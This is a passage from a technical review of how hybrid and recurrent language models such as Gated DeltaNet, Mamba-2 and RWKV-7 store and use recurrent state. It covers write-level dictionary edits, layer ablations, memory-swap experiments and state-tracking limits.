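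The deletion control also disrupts the memory more than skipping the token's update would, because it removes β v kᵀ but leaves the erasure in place. Suppose the memory already returns v for k, β is 0.5, and there is no decay. The readout stays at v whether the normal update is applied or skipped, but this deletion halves it. Removing the residual write u_t k_tᵀ instead would be less disruptive.

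It is also unclear what the atom restores. Its coefficient measures how much of the atom the whole state contains, and most of that amount may come from earlier tokens. The replacement leaves their contribution in place and adds the full amount on top of it. Bundles, which look nothing like the native writes, beat deletion almost as often as registers do (89.0% against 91.4%), and the difference could be due to chance.

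Another of Young's comparisons supports the same point. Young rebuilt the whole state with an unrestricted dictionary, took the leading singular pair of the result, scaled it to the size of the native write, and used it to replace that write. This beat deletion 91.36% of the time, compared with 91.25% for the rank-one atoms on the same positions. Young attributes the similar rates to a single direction that dominates the state, which both methods find. If so, adding more of that direction may be enough to pass the test, whatever the current token wrote. Inserting the leading singular pair of the state itself, without any dictionary, would be a useful control.

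### What deleting all the registers costs

In a separate test on 20 passages, deleting every register wherever it was active raised the model's prediction loss by 0.005 bits per token, a 0.35% increase in perplexity. Random rank-one writes of the same size raised the loss by 0.226 bits per token, or about 17% in perplexity.

The random writes show that this head can disturb the model, but not that the registers are important, because noise in a readout can do harm even if the original content was useless. According to *dQwen3.5* (2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 attention layers. With 16 heads in each recurrent layer, it has 288 state matrices, so the other heads can probably supply most of what one loses.

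A low average doesn't rule out lookups, though. If deleting registers increased the loss by 5 bits at one token in a thousand and had no effect elsewhere, the average increase would also be 0.005 bits. Those rare tokens could be ones where the model has to recall something like a phone number. Prompts that ask for something stated earlier would be a better test than ordinary web text.

The small effect is hard to reconcile with the replacement test, in which deleting a single write at layer 9 typically moved the output by 1.09. Young also reports median divergences of only 0.0004 to 0.0007 for individual registers in the same head, and attributes the larger figure of 0.40 to pooling all positions. Pooling can't fully explain the difference, because the median of a pooled set can't exceed the largest median of the groups in it, and registers supplied most of the positions. The figures must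 come from different procedures, so the ordering of atom, deletion and random atom within one test is more trustworthy than the size of any effect.

### Predicting how an edit changes the output

Young also gives a formula for how a small edit changes the score (logit) of a vocabulary token. By the recursion derived earlier for disturbances to the state, adding ε a bᵀ after token i changes the readout at token t by exactly

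ε (bᵀ A_{i+1} … A_t q_t) a.

The formula keeps the decay gates and drops the erase factors. If e_w is the row of the output embedding that produces the score for token w, then

change in score ≈ ε (α_{i+1} … α_t) (bᵀq_t) (aᵀe_w).

Dropping the erase factors is exact if either b or the query is orthogonal to all the later keys. It is also a good approximation when the later writes are weak or few. For random keys, though, the earlier estimate implies that the formula would overestimate the effect about sevenfold after 500 writes at β = 0.5.

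A single write can cause a larger error. If a later token writes under exactly b with β = 1, the true effect is zero, but the formula predicts no loss. Young argues that a register's key side overlaps with only a limited group of keys, but tokens with those keys can recur. One register, active at delimiters next to list numbers, fires on about one in 19 tokens. If those tokens write strongly under similar keys, each erases much of what the previous one stored.

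In the paper's atom v_i w_iᵀ, w_i is the key side, b, and v_i is the value side, a. In the appendix's derivation, w_i forms an inner product with the query, and v_i determines the direction of the readout. The notation is easy to misread because the paper compares the atom with k_t v_tᵀ, which suggests that v_i is the key.

The last factor, aᵀe_w, is also a shortcut. The vector a has 128 entries, while e_w is as long as the model's internal vectors, so their product is undefined without a map between the two spaces. In the appendix, this map is J, a matrix of derivatives that covers everything between the head's readout and the final vector. Young then replaces J a with a and folds the difference into G, the factor in front.

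Young reports a median R² of 0.98 for the formula's fit. In the main text, Young describes the formula as having "no fitted parameters" and gives G as the product of the decay gates. But in the appendix, Young fits G by least squares, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, atom and scored token. Young reports that the fitted values roughly follow the product of the gates, but much of the 0.98 may come from the fitting. The fit also holds only for the largest score changes, and R² falls to about 0.05 for the token ranked 50th.

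### Erasing and writing in a running model

To use the formula without fitting anything, Young computed the direction W_oᵀe_w from the output matrix and the vocabulary. Writing this direction into the state should raise the score of token w. In 2,000 trials with one edited position, the score moved in the predicted direction 84.6% of the time. Predictions of the size of the change were poor, with a correlation of 0.16 and an R² of −0.06, slightly worse than always guessing the average. The direction leaves out the normalisation, the output gate and all later layers, whose effects vary with the context.

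The erasure experiment used one atom, F412, and the vocabulary token that its deletion affected most, "space". At 150 positions where the atom was active, deleting the write lowered the log-probability of "space" by a median of 0.116 nats, reducing its probability by about 11%. This had no practical effect on the model's output, because "space" typically ranked about 68,000th among the possible next tokens even before the edit. Adding the atom at 150 positions where it was normally inactive had no significant effect, even at four times its usual strength.

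Writing a chosen direction into three consecutive positions had much larger effects. Each write was three times the size of the model's own write. Young counted how often the chosen token appeared in the next 20 tokens when the model always picked the most likely next token.

| Initial rank of the chosen token | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Three groups of tokens that didn't fit the context | 0% | 0% |

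The 100% figure covers 300 trials. At half the write size, the rate was 66.7%. All three rates are multiples of one third, which suggests that the 300 trials contain far fewer independent cases, perhaps because they repeat the same few prompts and tokens at different positions. Writes at six times the normal size worked less well than writes at three times.

These edits also don't depend on the dictionary, because their direction comes from the model's output weights. Their success shows that editing one head's state can push a word into the output, but it doesn't show that the learned atoms correspond to stored associations. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) steered Mamba-3 towards chosen concepts by changing its recurrent state and got the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials. Changing the state and the vectors between layers together never worked.

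Young strengthened dictionary atoms in Qwen3.5-4B while it generated text. Strengthening the atoms most active at sentence boundaries reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, averaged over 40 prompts. At twice that strength the count was 13.4, while random atoms at the doubled strength raised it to 19.0. The boundary atoms therefore affect something more specific than general text quality, although it isn't obvious why they should suppress line breaks. A similar attempt to increase proper nouns, in another layer, barely changed the share of capitalised words, which was 8.5% with the edit and 8.6% without it.

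### Different seeds, sizes and update rules

When Young retrains the dictionary from a different random starting point, fewer than 1% of atoms recur (counting a cosine above 0.9 as a match), while the numbers of registers and bundles vary by only 4 to 12%. A single state matrix has infinitely many decompositions into pairs, and requiring a sparse description of millions of states evidently doesn't make the decomposition unique. A label such as "proper-noun register" therefore describes an entry in one trained dictionary, not a fixed unit of the model.

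The next table compares one head from each model. Alignment is the median cosine between registers and native writes.

| Model | Layer type | Alignment | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Gated DeltaNet | 0.262 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Gated DeltaNet | 0.152 | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Gated DeltaNet | 0.085 | no result given |
| DeltaNet 1.3B | DeltaNet | 0.997 | 48.3% |
| Mamba-2 370M | Mamba-2 | 0.058 | 88.1% |
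| RWKV-7 1.5B | RWKV-7 | 0.180 | 45.3% |

Alignment falls as the Qwen models grow. An alignment of 0.085 means an atom accounts for less than 1% of a write's squared size. In the 4B model, replacement does no better than chance, even though the dictionary rebuilds the states with lower error than in the 0.8B model. Young concludes that training should reward matching the writes directly, which is plausible, since the current objective does not include them. One appendix passage gives a success rate above 89% across all Qwen sizes, which contradicts the 4B result.

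DeltaNet has the best alignment but fails the replacement test. Its state has no decay, and one direction holds 97.8% of the state's energy. The six registers align almost perfectly with this direction. But deleting one write from the accumulated state changes the output by only about 0.0002, which leaves little error for an atom to correct.

Mamba-2 has the worst alignment but a high success rate, so across these models, resemblance to the native write doesn't predict whether replacement works. The comparison also can't establish Young's claim that the shape of a model's write governs alignment. Young treats Mamba-2's write as diagonal, but each token also adds an outer product. RWKV-7 differs more clearly from Gated DeltaNet because it can erase under one key and write under another, which makes the combined change rank two. The score formula fails on Mamba-2 and the 4B Qwen model, with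 R² values just below zero. The generation edit had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials.

### Changing the write strength instead

A simpler way to edit a write is to scale it before it enters the state. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) does this in RWKV-6, a recurrent model without a delta rule, at tokens that mark tests in program code. The output changed steadily more as the scale increased. For Python, the divergence was 13 times as large with writes at nine times their normal strength as at half strength. This experiment, from April 2026, also steers a model through its recurrent writes, although Young presents the WriteSAE edits as the first steering of this kind in a recurrent layer, to the author's knowledge.

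In a delta-rule layer, a step with a changed β is still a valid update. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu et al., 2026) uses this to control how much a model relies on different parts of a prompt. Its prompts contain a passage supporting one answer, a user's insistence on another without evidence, or both. The model first quotes the user's claim and the relevant evidence. During a second run, the method multiplies β by 0.3 at the tokens of the claim and moves β partway towards 1 at the tokens of the evidence. It makes corresponding changes in the attention layers.

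Qwen3.5-9B followed the user's wrong claim in 6.0% of cases, down from 24.5%. Most of this drop can't be credited to the recurrent layers, because the method uses the same suppression factor in both kinds of layer. He and colleagues did vary the increase in β while leaving the other changes in place. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the passage supported.

| Increase in β at evidence tokens | Passage only | Passage and wrong claim |
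|---|---|---|
| Original model, no changes at all | 57.1% | 44.0% |
| None | 59.3% | 59.9% |
| Half of the distance to 1 | 62.1% | 58.2% |
| All the way to 1 | 67.6% | 62.6% |

Setting β to 1 gained 15 of 182 questions (8.3 percentage points) with only the passage present, and five with the wrong claim also present. In the latter case, the intermediate setting lost three questions. Stronger writes can thus make a pretrained hybrid model rely more on a passage. Because the edit applies to every Gated DeltaNet head at once, the results don't show which heads carry the evidence or whether a later query retrieves it as a key-value pair.

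Erasure can be edited separately from writing only if the layer has a separate erase step. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) adds one, with its own learned key, before the usual delta-rule write. With the gates fixed, erasing along other directions changed the readouts more than erasing along the learned ones, which suggests that training steers erasure away from content the layer still reads. The extra step also lowers recall at the original write keys, and the paper doesn't show whether individual erasures improve or worsen predictions.

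## What trained language models use the state for

Edits to single writes show that a state can influence the output, but not what a model normally stores there. To find out, researchers have removed whole layers, discarded one kind of memory partway through a prompt, and copied states between prompts. In hybrid models, exact lookup of a fact depends on the attention layers. The recurrent state influences the language and manner of the answer and signals to the attention layers what to look up.

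### Removing whole layers

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, measured the perplexity of Qwen3.5-0.8B on Wikipedia text after removing all layers of one kind. Perplexity rose from 7.6 to 268,337 without the 18 Gated DeltaNet layers, but only to 625 without the 6 attention layers. The comparison is uneven because the first test removed three times as many layers as the second. Both tests also removed the feed-forward networks in those layers, which transform each token separately.

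Removing 18 layers at random raised perplexity to 1.7 million on average, so removing the Gated DeltaNet layers did no more damage than removing a random selection. In five trials that each removed six random layers, the one that included the model's first layer gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, so removing the attention layers was somewhat worse than removing six typical layers.

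Falcon-H1-0.5B allows a cleaner comparison because each of its layers runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side, so either path can be silenced alone. Perplexity rose from 5.6 to 295 without Mamba-2 and to 17.7 without attention. But silencing a recurrent path also stops it from combining neighbouring tokens, so the rise in perplexity still doesn't measure how much the model relies on long-lived memory.

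### Discarding one memory before the question

Afendulev and colleagues intervene on the memories while leaving every layer in place. In their split-prefill experiment, the model first reads a context, such as a small dictionary. They save the KV cache and the recurrent states, including the last few inputs to the short convolutions. The model then processes a question with both memories or with one of them emptied. All layers work normally on the question, so any difference between these runs comes from what the emptied memory had carried over from the context.

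Two tasks test exact retrieval, from a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries and from a list of 4 to 10 items. The third gives an instruction to answer only in a certain language, followed by a question in English. The fourth describes a persona, such as a pirate, and another language model judges whether the answer fits the persona. The table gives scores in percent.

| Model | Memory kept | Dictionary | List | Language | Persona |
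|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Both | 100 | 100 | 97 | 69 |
| | State only | 0 | 0 | 70 | 49 |
| | KV cache only | 89 | 98 | 1 | 14 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Both | 100 | 96 | 94 | 71 |
| | State only | 0 | 0 | 79 | 28 |
| | KV cache only | 64 | 83 | 1 | 6 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | Both | 99 | 98 | 97 | 99 |
| | State only | 0 | 0 | 72 | 94 |
| | KV cache only | 99 | 91 | 1 | 8 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | Both | 100 | 100 | 96 | 80 |
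| | State only | 0 | 2 | 41 | 18 |
| | KV cache only | 85 | 96 | 25 | 33 |

With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B never retrieve an item but usually answer in the requested language. With only the KV cache, they retrieve most items but almost never answer in the requested language. Kimi Linear shows the same pattern. The pattern is much weaker in Falcon-H1-34B, which follows the persona better with only the KV cache than with only the state.

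A software fault could have produced the zeros. Many implementations silently ignore a restored state when the question arrives as one block of tokens, and the model then answers as if it had read no context. Afendulev and colleagues checked in every model that the restored state changed the output scores. In one model, the restored state had no effect until they fed in the question one token at a time.

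A score of zero is worse than guessing. A model that named a random item from a list of at most 10 would be right at least 10% of the time, or about 60 times in the 600 trials with each of the smaller models. So with only the state, the models evidently weren't choosing among the listed items. They may have lost the items, or they may have stopped answering in the expected form, in which case a correct answer could be marked wrong because the scoring counts only the first word. Comparing the probabilities of the right item and the other listed items would be a more sensitive test.

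### Crossing the memories of two prompts

Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state isn't an addressable memory, meaning that the model can't retrieve a specific item from it. They also caution that their method pairs a full state with an empty KV cache, which never occurs in normal use, and that this mismatch alone might disrupt retrieval.

A second experiment, state-swap, addresses this objection by leaving neither memory empty. Two contexts each contain a dictionary and an instruction to answer in a particular language, but the values and languages differ. The model receives the KV cache from one context and the recurrent state from the other, then a question about a key that both dictionaries contain. In Qwen3.5-4B, every answer gave the value from the context that supplied the KV cache, in the language specified by the context that supplied the state. At least 99% of answers did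 so in Falcon-H1-3B, and about 71% in Falcon-H1-34B.

The swap answers the objection well for language, because the language follows the state even when both memories are intact. It is weaker evidence about retrieval, because the attention layers have a complete dictionary and could supply the answer even if the state held a usable copy of the other dictionary. The experiment shows only which memory determines the output when the two disagree, so Afendulev and colleagues don't say that either memory lacks the other kind of information.

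A separate test shows that a model can retrieve information from the KV cache without acting on it. With only the KV cache, Qwen3.5-9B could name the requested language in English in 90% of trials, but it almost never answered in that language. The 4B model named it in half the trials.

A language instruction could work through the state without the model looking up an individual key-value pair. Queries tend to overlap because SiLU leaves most of their entries positive or small. The layer would therefore retrieve a value stored along their shared direction at every token, and that value could shift each next-word choice towards French, much as the directions that Young wrote into one head pushed a chosen word into the output. Nobody has checked whether the language signal takes this form. The contexts were also short, so the results don't show how long the state preserves an instruction in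 a long conversation.

### Recognising words that were never there

Psychologists study false memories by giving people a list such as bed, rest, pillow and dream, then asking whether it contained "sleep". Afendulev and colleagues gave the models the same test. The table shows how often each model answered that the word was in the list.

| Model | Memory kept | Related word, absent | Unrelated word, absent | Word present |
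|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | State only | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| | KV cache only | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | State only | 89% | 1% | 93% |
| | KV cache only | 1% | 0% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | State only | 29% | 1% | 48% |
| | KV cache only | 29% | 20% | 100% |

With the state alone, the two smaller models can distinguish related words from unrelated ones, but can barely distinguish listed words from related ones. The 27-billion-parameter model falsely recognizes related words no more often with the state alone than with the KV cache alone.

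Another version of the test uses compound words. For example, the list contains "sunflower" and "moonlight", and the question asks about "sunlight". With only its state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly accepted 32% of these compounds. It accepted 18% when only the first part was in the list and 5% when only the second was, so having both parts in the list has an extra effect. But it recognised just 53% of the compounds that really were in the list. Qwen3.5-27B doesn't show the extra effect. It accepted 52% when both parts were in the list, and 50% and 52% when only one was.

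According to Afendulev and colleagues, the state preserves the general meaning of the words and loses their identities. A store of key-value pairs with overlapping keys would make the same mistake, though. Suppose a head writes one value, meaning roughly "in the list", under the key of each of nine words, with β = 1 and no decay. Let all the keys, including the one for "sleep", have a cosine of 0.3 with one another. Each write then closes 30% of the remaining gap between the readout for "sleep" and the stored value, so after nine writes the memory returns

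1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 96%

of that value for "sleep", a word it never stored. For a word whose key is orthogonal to all nine, it returns nothing. False recognition is thus what crosstalk would produce, and it can't tell us whether the state is a summary or a lookup store with poorly separated keys.

### How recurrent layers direct the lookup

The state does take part in retrieval in another way. Zeng and colleagues examined this role with the eight-pair dictionary prompts from their state-copying experiment. Each prompt ends with the start of an answer, such as "The value of mango is", so the next token should be the value.

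Zeng and colleagues first cut Qwen3.5-9B off after each layer in turn. The shortened model chose among the eight values at random until it included attention layer 19, when its accuracy jumped two thirds of the way to the full model's. They call this layer the reader. The copied states that redirected 99% of answers came from the three Gated DeltaNet layers just before it, 16 to 18, which they call the Address block.

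Copying the Address block's output at the last token from a prompt that asks about another key also redirects 99% of answers, while copying its output at the dictionary's tokens has no effect. When Zeng and colleagues recomputed the reader's match scores without the block's contribution to the query, the reader picked the right entry in only about half the prompts. It was right every time when they removed the block's contribution to the keys instead. The block therefore mainly builds the query, which the attention layer uses to find the value in its KV cache.

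The identity of the requested key comes from the block's state. Replacing the block's input at the last token with the input from the other prompt, while leaving its own state in place, never changed the answer. However, the state doesn't have to carry that information very far, because the key appears again in the prepared start of the answer, a word or so before the last token. A head that forgets within ten tokens could carry it.

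Silencing the Address block hardly affected accuracy in this model, even though the reader's attention to the right entry fell from 83% to 6%. The right value's score advantage over a wrong one halved, but later attention layers still retrieved the answer. Their queries could use a weaker signal from other recurrent layers. The Address block's signal normally overrides this weaker signal.

The first three recurrent layers behave in the opposite way. Silencing them reduced accuracy to 1%, and silencing only the first reduced it to 5%. Yet copying their output at the last token between prompts never redirected an answer. Zeng and colleagues replaced the block with one fixed linear map, applied to each token separately, without losing any accuracy on the task. So the early block doesn't need a memory for this kind of retrieval. It evidently does more on ordinary text, since the replacement raised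 perplexity on Wikipedia from 10.6 to 44.7.

Building the query doesn't depend on the delta rule either. Granite 4.0, a family of hybrid models from IBM, uses Mamba-2 layers, which can't erase individual associations. Zeng and colleagues replaced the Address block of a 1-billion-parameter Granite model with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B, fitting linear maps to translate between the two models' internal vectors. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% when they put nothing in its place. The reverse replacement gave 95%.

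The next table gives results for six Qwen3.5 models, averaged over three prompt formats.

| Model | Accuracy with Address layers silenced | Answers redirected by copying their output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 100% | 98% |
| 35B-A3B | 34% | 75% |

In the four smaller models, one block sets the query for three successive attention layers. In the two largest, several blocks each guide their own attention layers, and an answer changes only if all of them receive the other prompt's information. The models that activate all their parameters for every token become less dependent on these layers as they grow. The 35B model, which activates only about 3 billion parameters per token, does not follow this trend.

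### States saved before and after the question

One study finds that the state contributes nothing to retrieval, while the other finds that it determines which item the model retrieves. The results are compatible because the studies save the state at different times.

Afendulev and colleagues save the recurrent state before the model reads the question. When they empty the state and keep the KV cache, the recurrent layers still process the question and can build a query from it, so retrieval mostly works. When they keep the state and empty the KV cache, the recurrent layers can build the same query, but the attention layers have no dictionary to search. Zeng and colleagues copy the state after the model has read nearly the whole prompt, when the state already contains the requested key.

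A third study seems to contradict the first. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026) convert one model's memories into a form that another can use. In both model pairs, emptying the recurrent states while keeping the attention caches made the receiving model miss every hidden fact. But the transferred memories seem to cover the question as well as the text, in which case emptying the states would remove the information from which the recurrent layers build the query. Emptying the states also disrupted the models more generally. With empty Gated DeltaNet states, Qwen3.8-27B began a new system message in 237 of 300 answers to questions about a passage.

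The same work offers more direct evidence about where the facts are stored. With one imperfect translation, Kimi Linear recalled only 13% of the hidden facts exactly. Giving the model its own correct cache in a single attention layer raised this to 100%, but when it was instead given all 20 of its own correct recurrent states, it recalled only 3%. *LatentPort* (2026), which passes memories from a 4-billion-parameter hybrid model to a 9-billion-parameter one, finds that the receiver benefits from more than the KV cache. However, the paper acknowledges that its controls can't show whether the document-specific part of that benefit comes from the recurrent matrices.

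None of these experiments shows a hybrid model reading a dictionary's pairs out of a state matrix. Zeng and colleagues' copying experiment can't show this, because both of its prompts contain the same dictionary. The state-only condition of split-prefill comes closest to testing this, and none of the Gated DeltaNet models, including Olmo Hybrid, showed retrieval in that condition.

### Models with no attention to fall back on

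The small DeltaNets that Larson and Arora and colleagues trained on recall had no softmax attention, and the models' answers came through the recurrent state. The zeros in hybrid models therefore can't be due to the update rule. They more likely arise because attention layers learn exact lookup easily, so training puts little pressure on the recurrent layers in the same model to learn it too.

Merrill and colleagues trained small models on lines of code that define a list of bits and then look up the bit at one position. A transformer and a hybrid were almost always right. A pure Gated DeltaNet was right 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing gives 50%. A model would get the same accuracy by knowing about 43 of the 64 bits, or 45 of the 128, and guessing the rest. So the layer retrieves a good deal from its state, but hardly more when the list is twice as long.

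The gap also appears on language tasks. *Gated DeltaNet-2* reports an average score of 28.1 on six tests for a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet and 39.1 for a hybrid with sliding-window attention, which covers only recent tokens.

### A running result in place of stored pairs

State-tracking tasks require the model to update its memory at each step, for example to follow the position of a ball under shuffled cups or the values of variables in a program. The model can answer from the current result alone, without a record of the individual updates.

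Suppose a state matrix holds the value v_a under the key (1, 0) and v_b under (0, 1), and the program swaps the two variables. The layer can't simply write v_b under the first key, because it computes what to write from the current token and not from the matrix. It can use an erasure to rearrange the contents instead. With k = (1, −1)/√2, β = 2, no decay and a written value of zero, the transition matrix is

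I − 2kkᵀ, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

Multiplying S by this matrix exchanges its two columns, so the first key now returns v_b and the second returns v_a. The same matrix works for any two values. With β = 1, every entry of the transition matrix is ½, so both keys return the average of v_a and v_b, and the difference between them is lost. An exact swap needs the eigenvalue 1 − β to be −1, which means β = 2. Olmo Hybrid allows β to approach 2, but Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear keep it below 1.

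Merrill and colleagues tested how much the wider range matters, again with small models trained on short programs. In the tracking task, the program repeatedly reassigns five variables, and the model then has to give the value of one. In the combined task, the variables are positions in a list of bits, so the model has to track a position and then retrieve the bit stored there.

| Model | Variable after 128 updates | One of 128 bits | Both combined, size 128 |
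|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | near 100% | 68% | well below the hybrid |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | 22% | 67% | well below the hybrid |
| Hybrid, β up to 2 | near 100% | 100% | near 100% |
| Hybrid, β up to 1 | 36% | 100% | 57% |

The wider range has a large effect on tracking and almost none on recall. The transformer had near-perfect recall, but its tracking deteriorated quickly as the number of updates grew. The pure Gated DeltaNet had the opposite problem. A hybrid can solve the combined task by tracking the position and then looking up the bit, or by looking up the candidate bits first and then applying the swaps to them.

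These models were trained only on the test programs, so the results show what the layers can do but not what a language model does with ordinary text. Olmo Hybrid may track variables through its state, which would explain why it lost most of its score on variable assignments in the earlier replay experiments once it lacked older writes. However, no one has looked for the running values in its matrices.

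*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) shows that a Gated DeltaNet head can track parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even) even in the narrower range, with β no higher than 1, if each bit takes up two tokens. The proof assumes fixed-precision rounding, which seems essential. In exact arithmetic, two steps with β no higher than 1 can't swap a pair of states, because a product of two transition matrices with no negative eigenvalues has none either. It is therefore doubtful that a trained network would learn the construction.

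Steifer also proves an advantage for hybrids on a task that asks for one bit of a list, flipped if the list's parity is odd. A model with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer without generating intermediate tokens. At the same fixed precision, attention alone must generate a number of intermediate tokens that grows as a power of the input length. Gated DeltaNet alone needs at least n − 1 bits of state for a list of n bits, however many intermediate tokens it generates. Unlike Merrill and colleagues' corresponding result for transformers, Steifer's does not depend on an unproved conjecture in complexity theory.

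### Errors that the layer can't correct

A trained layer can't necessarily repeat an update hundreds of times, even if it can represent the update exactly. When β is computed as twice a sigmoid, it always falls slightly short of 2. At β = 1.99, each swap shrinks the difference between the two stored values by 1%, leaving about 28% of it after 128 swaps.

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that a delta-rule layer that tracks arrangements perfectly cannot correct errors that move its state from one arrangement towards another. Two identical swaps cancel out, so they must return the state to the matrix it held before, whichever arrangement that matrix represents. For given inputs, the new state is a linear function of the old one plus a fixed write. If the two swaps leave the matrices for two arrangements unchanged,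 they therefore also preserve the difference between those matrices. An error that moves the state part of the way from one matrix to the other is a fraction of that difference, so the swaps preserve it too. Later errors add to it until the arrangements become hard to tell apart. A nonlinear recurrent network can avoid this because its update can pull nearby states back towards the correct one.

Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 steps, then tested them on sequences of up to 1,000 steps to find the greatest length at which accuracy was still at least 90%. The table shows the best result over several settings and random seeds.

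| Model | Layers | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Reordering 3 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 1 | 1,000 | not learned | not learned |
| | 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| | 2 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Simple nonlinear network (tanh) | 1 or 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2 matched Gated DeltaNet's results exactly, so finer control over decay and erasure didn't help. Gated DeltaProduct, which applies several delta-rule steps per token, stayed accurate longer with one layer but still fell short of the nonlinear network. Parity is an easy case because it has only two states. Each flip changes the sign of an error without making it grow, and odd and even remain distinguishable as long as the error stays small.

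The theorem doesn't predict how soon a model fails. One linear network with a gate that depends only on the input reordered three objects correctly for 1,000 steps, even though it can't correct its errors. Chung and colleagues suggest that adding attention or nonlinear layers might let a model correct its errors, but their error analysis covers only recurrent layers.
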